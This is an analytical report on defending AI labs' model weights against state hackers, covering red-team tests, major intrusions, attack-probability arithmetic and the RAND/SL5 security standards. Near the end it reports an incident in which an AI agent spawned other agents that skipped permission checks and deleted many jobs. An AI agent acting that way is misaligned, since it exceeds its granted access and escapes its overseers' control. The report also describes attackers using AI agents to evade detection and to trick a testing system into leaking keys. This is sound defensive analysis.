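Unlike an auditor's list of questions, an attack test can show whether controls work together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian agencies, has published accounts of several such tests. In early 2023 its red team used the methods of a state attacker against a federal agency, without warning the defenders. The team broke into one part of the network through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw, and into another through phishing. It then found unprotected administrator passwords and took full control of the agency's Windows network. From there it reached another organisation through a trusted connection, and the defenders did not notice the intrusion for about five months.

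In 2022, CISA tested a large infrastructure organisation that it described as having a mature security posture. The testers still moved between several of its sites without detection, and when they deliberately tried to set off an alarm, nobody responded. But multifactor authentication, an ordinary control, kept them out of one of the organisation's most sensitive systems, and they ran out of time before they could break into another. An attacker with no deadline might have found a way round the authentication.

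The Pentagon's tests of weapon systems gave similar results. GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and reported in 2018 that testers had routinely found critical flaws in nearly all the systems under development. The testers often took control of systems with fairly simple tools and went largely unnoticed. Some officials responsible for the systems believed they were secure and dismissed the results as unrealistic. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment when it was tested again.

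These results are alarming, but they are not a random sample. CISA publishes the tests that it thinks others can learn from, and a test in which the defenders caught the intruders on the first day may offer fewer lessons. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often a state would succeed against an average agency. CISA may also run fewer tests in future. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) reports that CISA's staff has shrunk by nearly a third since January 2025.

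### The Mythos test on classified systems

Warner, the Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also publicly described a government attack test. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

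An anonymous official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests together, and the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it, get that code to the right machine and reach the data behind it.

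Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that the remark should not be taken literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he regretted leaving out those caveats. The article also corrects a rumour that Mythos had hacked the NSA from outside, explaining that the NSA was testing its own networks.

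The official's version is safer to rely on because the official was discussing the test itself, while Warner was repeating a conversation as he argued for compulsory testing of new AI models. But the official was anonymous and the NSA declined to comment, so neither version is easy to check. Nobody has published how many systems the testers tried, what access they started with or whether the defenders noticed.

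The model's starting access matters most. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers presumably ran the model from inside or gave it a connection that an outsider would not have. If so, the test measured how well the systems would hold up after an attacker had got past the separation, not how well the separation itself works. That is still useful to know, because RAND assumes, at its higher security levels, that the attacker may already have a way in.

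More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They opposed restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. If they were right, other attackers could already have had tools of similar quality, and a flaw that an auditor lists for repair next year may be easier to exploit than planners assumed when they scheduled the repair.

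### Do audit scores predict breaches or test results?

The federal agency study has the most direct evidence on breaches, because it compares incidents with the scores inspectors general gave each agency. From 2012 to 2015 these scores were out of 100 and covered ten areas, including access control, training and incident response. Pang and Tanriverdi found that old systems were less of a problem at agencies with high scores. This held for unauthorised access, missing equipment and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic, but not clearly for incidents as a whole.

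Their coefficients also give a rough idea of how much a better score helps. For a hypothetical agency that spent nothing on new systems, a score ten points higher was associated with about 27% fewer cases of unauthorised access and about 8% fewer incidents overall, though the overall result was of borderline statistical significance. The benefit shrinks as the share spent on new systems rises, and the published figures are too heavily rounded to show how much would remain at an average agency. Some of the association may also arise because inspectors general give lower scores after a recent breach.

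Government-wide incident totals are less useful. According to Security Magazine, the number of agencies with the top rating in a separate OMB assessment rose from 62 to 72 between fiscal 2018 and 2019, while reported incidents fell by 8%. The official report linked the fall to better security programmes. In fiscal 2023 incidents rose by nearly 10%, to 32,211, and Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024) reports that agencies had improved their detection. The totals cannot show whether the ratings work, because better security could plausibly explain either a fall or a rise in incidents.

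Changes in reporting rules can greatly affect incident counts. US federal agencies reported 77,183 incidents in fiscal 2015 and 30,899 in fiscal 2016, a fall of 60%, after OMB stopped requiring them to report incidents that had no effect on their operations.

There is even less evidence on whether audit scores predict the results of attack tests. CISA did not name the organisations in its two accounts, so outsiders cannot look up their audit ratings, and the Mythos accounts don't identify any systems. A proper comparison would need the audit scores of several dozen agencies and the results of similar attacks on each, including failed ones. The government could publish these scores and results without naming the agencies, but it does not appear to have done so.

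A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. OPM's auditors found missing controls that would have made the theft harder, and a lab that receives similar findings should act on them, whichever attackers it expects. A high score means the auditor found few gaps in the areas it checked. It is weak evidence that the lab would notice a skilled intruder, because CISA's testers went undetected even at an organisation that CISA considered mature.

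## Adjusting the estimate for state attackers

The Israeli survey suggests that a large company missing several standard controls can cut its yearly chance of an incident by about a quarter if it adds them. A company that a government has singled out should expect a smaller reduction, because the attacker will keep trying instead of moving on to an easier victim.

States also use routes that standard controls don't cover. Installing updates promptly doesn't protect against a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Two-factor login won't stop an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, because the employee can pass both checks. And an intruder who has taken over a supplier may get in through a connection that the company's systems trust.

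### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let q be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−q)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1−(1−q)^k.

| Chance per attempt (q) | 10 attempts | 60 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.175% | 2% | 10% | 30% |

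A control that cuts q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 5% to 2.5% halves the risk from an attacker who tries once. Against 60 attempts, it lowers the risk only from 95% to 78%. Reducing that risk to 10% would require cutting q to about 0.175%, roughly 1/28 of the original 5%. These inputs are illustrative, but 60 attempts is not many for an operation in RAND's OC4 class, which has 100 people for a year.

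In the survey's example, five extra controls cut a high-risk firm's yearly chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, which raises its chance of a year without one from 19% to 42%. If the firm faced many independent attempts, the controls must have cut q by about half (48%), because ln(0.42) ÷ ln(0.19) is 0.52. That reduced that firm's yearly risk by 28%. Halving q would reduce the yearly risk by 18% for a firm facing 60 state attempts at 5% each, and by less than 1% for a firm facing 200. These figures are generous, because they assume that the controls work as well against an intelligence service as against criminals.

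### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are not independent, which can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic when one strong control defeats a whole family of attempts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has a hidden weakness that gives each attempt a 10% chance of success, and that every attempt fails without it. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds falls from 95% to about 50%. Removing a route therefore protects much better against a persistent attacker than making every route slightly harder.

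The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from failure. An attacker whose forged email fails may still find out which login system the company uses. If q starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is 91%, compared with 45% if q stays at 1%.

Detection can change the result even more. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the whole campaign down. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then at most q ÷ (1−(1−q)(1−d)). With q at 5% and d at 20%, that comes to 21%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. Halving q lowers it to 11%, so standard controls regain nearly all of their value when defenders can detect a campaign and stop it.

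A state can also try again after being caught, using new servers and malware. If it runs five separate campaigns like this one, its chance of succeeding at least once is 69%, or 45% if q is halved.

Defenders have more chances to stop an intruder who has entered a lab's office network, because the intruder still has to find the weights, get access to them and copy them out. If that takes five steps, and the lab has a 30% chance of noticing each one in time to stop the theft, the intruder will complete all five only 17% of the time.

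### Microsoft and SolarWinds

In most of the best-documented state intrusions at well-funded organisations, an ordinary security control failed. The table also includes the CIA, which lost its secrets to an employee.

| Victim | Way in | Time before discovery | Control that could have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Stolen signing key | At least a month | Regular replacement of keys |
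| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Guessed password | About seven weeks | Multifactor authentication |
| SolarWinds' customers, 2020 | Tampered software update | About nine months | Blocking servers' outgoing connections |
| US telecom companies, discovered in 2024 | Stolen logins and known flaws | Months, perhaps years | Updates and narrower administrator rights |
| CIA, 2016 | Employee with access | About a year | Monitoring of users' activity |

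Microsoft pledged in August 2021 to spend $20 billion on security over five years, although the pledge also covered the security products it sells. Less than two years later, a group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes how Storm-0558 used a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 to forge the digital passes that admit people to their mailboxes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for business and government mailboxes too.

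Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, and that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. Coupang later made much the same mistake with its own signing key.

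The State Department discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its staff had written a rule to flag unusual entries. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alert anyway. Microsoft then pursued 46 theories about how the group got the key, and had not confirmed any of them when the Board finished its review.

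The Board did partly blame a lack of investment, writing that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Still, Microsoft, with its $20 billion pledge, could easily have afforded to replace its keys. It stopped replacing them because doing so had threatened the reliability of its service, and a larger budget would not have removed that conflict.

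The case also shows how persistent a state group can be. Security researchers link Storm-0558 to attacks on Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, and on the security company RSA in 2011. In 2021 the group entered Microsoft's corporate network through the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, the group almost immediately began phishing for the same mailboxes.

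In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders read senior staff's email and later reached source code and internal systems. Microsoft said they got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. Turning on multifactor authentication would have cost almost nothing, but it required someone to know the account still existed.

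The same Russian service attacked SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software manages computer networks. It hid malicious code in Orion updates that SolarWinds sent out from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye found the code in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own tools.

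This attack reached customers through a basic security control, installing updates promptly, and customers who delayed were not exposed. The victims included Microsoft and the US Treasury, so customers' large budgets did not prevent it. Blocking the Orion servers' outgoing connections was an inexpensive measure that did help. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that some victims' firewalls had done this, and that it had seen no further break-in at those organisations. It added that the measure would not stop every kind of intrusion and might be impractical for some agencies.

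### The American telecom companies

Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, broke into at least nine US telecom companies, including AT&T and Verizon. Unlike South Korean carriers, American carriers don't have to publish their security budgets, so there is no spending figure to compare with these breaches.

The Salt Typhoon hackers used stolen logins and a flaw in Cisco network equipment that had been public since 2018, according to Route Fifty's *Salt Typhoon hackers exploited stolen credentials and a 7-year-old software flaw* (2025). *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and foreign partners, reports that the hackers had been active since at least 2021 and were having considerable success with publicly known flaws. Investigators had seen no use of zero-days (previously unknown flaws), but they may have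 missed some, because the agencies also said there was a critical gap in their knowledge of how the hackers got in.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, White House official Anne Neuberger told reporters that the hackers had taken over a single administrator account at one carrier, giving them access to more than 100,000 routers. She also said that many of the companies had not kept adequate logs. That helps to explain why the hackers were still in the networks about six months after the investigation began, as Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports.

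More money might have helped here. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* reproduces a February 2026 letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that carriers had taken few protective measures because of the cost. Updating thousands of routers that carry live calls is expensive and can interrupt service. Other missing controls were cheap. In the committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, an expert witness complains that even ordering a pizza sometimes requires two-factor login, while carriers had failed to adopt such basic measures.

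The hackers may also have had help that no carrier could have stopped by spending more on its own security. The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks* reports a House committee's finding that three Chinese state-owned carriers kept equipment and network links in American data centres after losing their US licences. The committee thinks this equipment and these links may have helped keep the hackers' infrastructure running.

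### The CIA's insider

In spring 2016 a CIA employee copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools and documents. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the files. The CIA's security budget is secret, but the agency had unusually strong reasons to protect these files and plenty of expertise in stealing files from others.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the unit's day-to-day security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, no effective controls stopped them from copying files to removable drives, and nobody monitored what users did on the network. Yet the network was certified and met all the agency's requirements at the time, so it could have done well in a compliance audit.

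The task force thought monitoring might have prevented the theft. The CIA already used it on its main network but had been slow to extend it, "due to resource choices and cultural resistance". Money was therefore part of the problem, but the task force placed more emphasis on a culture that favoured creativity and collaboration over security. Researchers at a frontier lab may well have the same preference.

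The task force wrote that if the employee had passed the files to a foreign government instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still not have known about the theft. The task force could not determine how much data the employee had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. This is encouraging for anyone protecting model weights, because the folder was better secured and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. The evidence is thin, though, because WikiLeaks might have chosen not to publish the folder, and the upper estimate of the theft is large enough to include it.

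These cases don't show that a few cheap controls keep states out. An investigator who works backwards from a breach will nearly always find a control that would have stopped it. The Review Board called the 2023 Microsoft intrusion preventable, and it was probably right about the route Storm-0558 used. But the group might have found another, and its record since 2009 suggests that it would have kept looking.

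### Two companies that contained an intruder

T-Mobile is the most useful comparison with the other American carriers because its extra security spending is public. To settle lawsuits over a 2021 breach, it agreed to spend an extra $150 million on security through 2023, according to CBS News' *T-Mobile agrees to pay customers $350M in settlement over massive data breach*. The law firm Hunton says this was on top of its planned budget for 2022 and 2023.

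The first results were poor. A 2023 breach at T-Mobile affected 37 million customers, according to Claims Journal's *US Reaches $31.5 Million Settlement With T-Mobile Over Data Breaches* (2024). In the settlement, T-Mobile agreed to pay a $15.75 million penalty and spend the same amount on security over two years, partly to fix what the regulator called "foundational security flaws".

Two months later, T-Mobile said it had contained an intrusion before it spread beyond its routers (Insurance Journal, 2024). Its security chief wrote in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024) that the intruders had come in from the network of another provider connected to T-Mobile's. *T-Mobile says it stopped hackers from breaching systems* (Axios, 2024) reports that the security team noticed unauthorised users running commands on network devices. T-Mobile then cut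 the connection. This was still a breach, because intruders who can run commands on a router have already gained unauthorised access.

Simon credits T-Mobile's "massive investment" in layered defences, monitoring and rapid response. The company had also separated its networks and required multifactor authentication for all staff. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that extra money helped against a state, but it has several weaknesses. T-Mobile could not confirm that the attacker was Salt Typhoon. It has few landline networks and operates almost entirely in the US, which makes its systems easier to secure than its rivals'. It also published the account within weeks of noticing the attack, when it had an interest in reassuring customers.

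Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network and sells security services, is an example of why early claims of success should be treated with caution. In October 2023 an attacker used data stolen from Okta, its login supplier, to get into its systems. Cloudflare said at the time that it had contained the attack, which it had noticed more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. The claim of containment turned out to be wrong, as TechTarget's *Cloudflare discloses breach related to stolen Okta data* points out. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of exposed credentials but missed four, which it believed were unused.

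In mid-November an intruder, probably working for a state, returned with those credentials. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that the intruder read internal documents about passwords and remote access, and gathered 76 collections of source code that Cloudflare later assumed were stolen. Access controls, firewall rules and hardware login keys blocked the intruder's attempts to reach other systems.

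Nine days after the first probe, the intruder added an account to an administrator group. An automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account 35 minutes after that. The last evidence of the intruder dates from the next morning. At a lab that kept its systems well separated, an intruder with the same access might have taken research code but not the weights.

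Much of Cloudflare's technical staff spent almost six weeks on the clean-up, replacing more than 5,000 credentials and examining 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder. The company also returned equipment from a new data centre to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it. Replacing the four credentials in October would have avoided this work, though the attacker might later have found another way in.

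### Why known cases give no success rate

These cases include more failures than successes, but the ratio is almost useless for estimating how often states succeed. Many state intrusions never become public, and failed attacks become public even less often, since the victim may not recognise that a state was behind the attack and has little reason to publish it.

Suppose a state attacks 100 companies and breaks into 30. Ten of those intrusions become public, and two of the 70 companies that kept the state out publish accounts of how they did it. The state then succeeded in 10 of the 12 public cases, or 83%. That figure would be the same if the state had broken into 90 companies, ten of those intrusions had become public, and two of the other ten companies had published accounts. We therefore can't tell from the public cases whether the true success rate is 30% or 90%.

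Even the well-known cases are incompletely documented. AT&T and Verizon refused to give the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat the security assessments they had commissioned after Salt Typhoon. The official investigation of the campaign was never finished, which CyberScoop reports is one of the biggest career regrets of one former member.

A lab therefore can't take q or k from the public record. It can estimate q for particular routes by hiring skilled testers, and it can check how well its plans would work if k were 10, 60 or 200.

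### How AI changes the cost of an attempt

Even states used to be short of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and people skilled enough to use them, which limited how many attacks they could run. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how attackers used its Claude models to ease both shortages, in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

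A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search network device software for flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, but in its own lab the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. If small groups can find zero-days this easily, installing updates promptly will stop a smaller share of attacks than it did when Salt Typhoon could rely on a flaw from 2018.

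Most of the intrusions so far have been conventional. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports stolen credentials and unpatched devices throughout. One activist did use a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to take over at least four sites, so the article's claim that none of the intrusions relied on a novel technique is slightly too strong. The larger change is in speed and volume. Some break-ins took two or three hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once.

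Cheaper attempts mean a larger k in the formula. An OC4 operation with a budget of $10 million can afford 60 attempts at about $167,000 each. If AI cut that cost to a tenth, the same budget would cover 600 attempts, and keeping the risk at 10% would require a q of about 0.018%. The factor of ten is only an example, because nobody has measured the real reduction. Whatever the reduction is, the required q falls almost exactly in proportion to the cost.

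AI also makes attackers harder to detect. A Russian group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote the software until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic wrote that this had shifted the burden back onto defenders, who used to slow attackers down each time they learned to recognise a tool. In the earlier example, if the chance of detecting a failed attempt fell from 20% to 5%, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 21% to 51%.

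AI companies are already targets of these methods. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into handing over its access keys for several AI models. The same attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed, though the company has an interest in saying so. The attacker wanted to use the model and apparently did not try to copy its weights, but the attack shows how quickly one person can now target many companies.

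### What AI gives defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and a fix protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, while a defender has to wait for the vendor's update, test it and install it on every affected machine. Several carriers still hadn't installed Cisco's fix years after it came out. AI can write and test fixes faster, but carriers still have to be willing to restart their routers to install them.

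Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time, despite some progress in using AI for defence. That seems right for most organisations, which have too many old systems to fix quickly.

Monitoring is a more promising use of AI. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because its staff followed up an alert that could easily have been another false alarm. AI systems could examine every such alert at any hour. If that raised the chance of detecting each failed attempt from 20% to 40%, the attacker's overall chance of success in the earlier example would fall from 21% to 12%. The gain would be smaller against attackers who use AI to practise avoiding detection.

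Developers can also watch for attackers on their own services, which is how Anthropic found the operations it described. They would miss a state that runs open models itself, because that use leaves no record with any AI company. Rescorla notes that sophisticated users can do this, and that open models are already powerful enough for many purposes.

A lab is better placed than a telecom company to benefit from AI in defence, because it can keep its weights on relatively few machines and remove most of the software from those machines. It could then have AI examine all the remaining code and every attempt to read the weights. The lab would also have to protect the AI reviewer, since an intruder who controlled it could switch off the alerts.

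## Setting the level of protection and measuring a lab's gap

A lab can decide which attackers it wants to keep out, and compare its defences with those experts think are needed to stop them, even if it does not know how likely a state is to steal its weights. Each security level on RAND's scale corresponds to a class of attacker, so the difficult part is choosing the class.

### Choosing a target

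The choice of protection level depends on who the attacker is, what it wants to take and how long the lab needs to keep it secret. The table shows illustrative answers for three models.

| Asset | Attacker | Time it must stay secret | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model that rivals have overtaken | Organised criminals | A few months | SL3 |
| Best model on public sale | A capable state's standard operations | About a year | SL4 |
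| Unreleased model that can automate AI research | A capable state's top-priority operation | Several years | SL5 |

The same government could be the attacker in both the second and third rows. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by the non-profit SL5 Task Force, takes the third row as its main case. A lab close to automating its own research would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Rival governments would have strong reasons to steal that model or to stop the lab from using it.

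A short period of secrecy helps the defender because a state has less time to organise an operation, though it helps less if the state is already inside one of the lab's suppliers. The lab also has to start work before that period begins. If SL5 takes three years to build, it can't protect a model due next year, so a lab that starts now is choosing the protection for a model it hasn't trained yet.

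A lab can set different target levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The least protected route to an asset determines its level, so an isolated network does not make up for a lack of checks on administrators.

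### What changes from SL3 to SL5

If a foreign intelligence service recruited one of a lab's administrators, that person might need a colleague's approval to open the model weights at SL3, and monitoring software might flag any copying. But these defences mostly run on computers managed by administrators, so an intruder who takes over enough accounts may be able to switch the defences off.

At SL4, an attacker can't steal the weights just by taking over accounts, because the weights are on an isolated network and no account can change the hardware that limits what leaves it. At SL5, the lab also has to defend against an attacker who has tampered with the chips before delivery, recruited a second employee or picked up radio signals from the machines.

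The higher levels change how people work as well as what the lab buys. At SL3, researchers can still work much as they would at any careful technology company. Under the SL5 draft, they could not type commands directly into a system that holds the weights. All code for those systems would first have to pass testing and be cryptographically signed.

### The SL5 Standard

The Task Force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, lists 43 controls in ten families, taken from the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

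A lab could adopt all 43 measures in the draft and still fall short of SL5. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and leaves most of the ordinary controls of a high-security government system to later versions. Ten of the 43 mainly refer to existing government guidance on supply chains. Most of the new material concerns networks, chips, buildings and staff.

The lab develops, trains and uses its protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. The lab trains and runs models inside these enclaves. Experiments that an AI model designs run outside them, in confined environments with few privileges.

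Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. The draft doesn't give a figure, but if a model's weights take up one terabyte and copying them should take at least a year, the limit would be 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds, or about 32 kilobytes a second. For three years, it would be about 11 kilobytes a second.

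A cap of 32 kilobytes a second allows about 8,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes per token. That would be enough for 80 AI researchers each writing 100 tokens a second but far too little for a popular public chatbot, so the cap suits an internal model much better than a commercial one. Larger weights allow a higher cap, and a lab can save capacity by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

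The calculation has to cover every copy. If ten enclaves hold the same weights under the same cap, a thief could take a different tenth from each and finish in about five weeks. Compression would shorten the theft further.

The cap also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange far more data than the cap allows. The draft proposes that staff carry the data between buildings on encrypted disks. It lists multi-site training as an open problem and notes that it may be infeasible.

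**Chips.** AI chips normally take instructions from a host computer, so an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the weights as the chip uses them. The draft calls for chips that block the host's access to their memory, encrypt data passing between chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. According to the draft, current products fall short. For instance, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's processor, and chip makers' security does not cover physical attacks.

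Even signed code may be unsafe, because an intruder could run several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, although none of them would do so alone. One possible solution is for the chip to accept only approved sequences. Chip makers have to build in such features before they finalise a design, so a lab would need to ask for them before then.

**Buildings.** The draft's physical rules are based on those for the facilities where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with radio shielding and no windows except where safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors that admit only authorised staff, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. The racks that hold the weights need shielding that reduces the power of radio signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). All this is much easier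 to build into a new data centre than to add to one already in operation.

**Staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two tiers also require interviews with the applicant and referees. Only people in the top tier may enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. A lab would have to start vetting them long before the room opened.

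Vetting may be the weakest part of the plan. A company can't search government intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts, and state privacy laws may limit how closely it can monitor its employees. The Task Force says that companies may need the government's help to vet people adequately, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law.

**Suppliers and data.** Labs would keep an inventory of their suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors and inspect important components, for example with X-rays. Links between sites need two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Labs also have to screen outside training data for hidden attacks on their models, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably against a skilled attacker.

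The draft draws on the knowledge of people who would have to apply it. Its acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though this doesn't imply that they endorse it. But a lab's own security chief can certify its buildings under the draft, and the Task Force itself asks whether that gives real assurance. Given how many audited organisations have failed attack tests, outside inspection seems the minimum requirement for a level of protection this high.

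The timetable may also be too slow. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successors on its own. If either forecast is right, a lab that reaches SL5 in 2029 will have spent a year or more without SL5 while holding the kind of model SL5 is meant to protect.

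### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who briefed reporters on Salt Typhoon when she worked at the White House, thought the labs' spending on security didn't match what they say about risk. She thought they could do much more and that the law should require it.

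Anthropic replied that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't see whether a lab enforces its approval rules or how many people can bypass them. The true level could be higher or lower than RAND found.

The sources also differ slightly on the companies' security level. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3, not "at or just below" it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. The difference matters for a lab worried about criminals or insiders, but under every assessment both companies are at least one full level below what RAND recommends against a state's standard operations.

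Anthropic's own account supports that conclusion. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the appendix on weight security in the company's risk report of 14 August 2026. Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are explicitly not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

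The appendix lists ten controls. The table sets them beside the closest requirements in the SL5 draft.

| Area | Anthropic's controls, August 2026 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing data | Bandwidth limits | Hardware cap low enough to make copying the weights impractical |
| Access to weights | Approval by two people | Approval by two people, including one from the top vetting tier |
| Software | Only approved programs run | Only tested and signed code runs, and the chips check the signature |
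| Network | Segmentation | No connection to outside networks |
| Logins and devices | Hardware security keys; authorised devices; hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Chips also prove their identity to each other |
| Location | Limits on where cloud storage can be; no privileged operations from unapproved network locations | Weights stay in shielded buildings |
| Monitoring | Central monitoring for unusual activity | Also tracks outgoing data and watches staff more closely in higher tiers |

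The two lists differ in what an attacker has to defeat, though they look similar enough that an auditor who only asked whether Anthropic had each type of control might find little missing. For example, segmentation restricts the connections between networks, while the SL5 draft removes the outside connection altogether. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies them.

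Another incident in the same risk report shows that a control can exist without covering everything. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents. It found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters. No weights are known to have leaked, but Anthropic might not have noticed if an agent had only copied a file.

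Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at suppliers whose security varies, and better models help attackers. Its efforts to stop rivals from training on Claude's answers also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the company for still leaving state attackers out of scope, and writes that the theft of its "Model 2" would be extremely bad. Anthropic has no plans to release that model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 is a good candidate for stricter isolation because, with no customers to serve, it can work behind a much lower cap on outgoing data.

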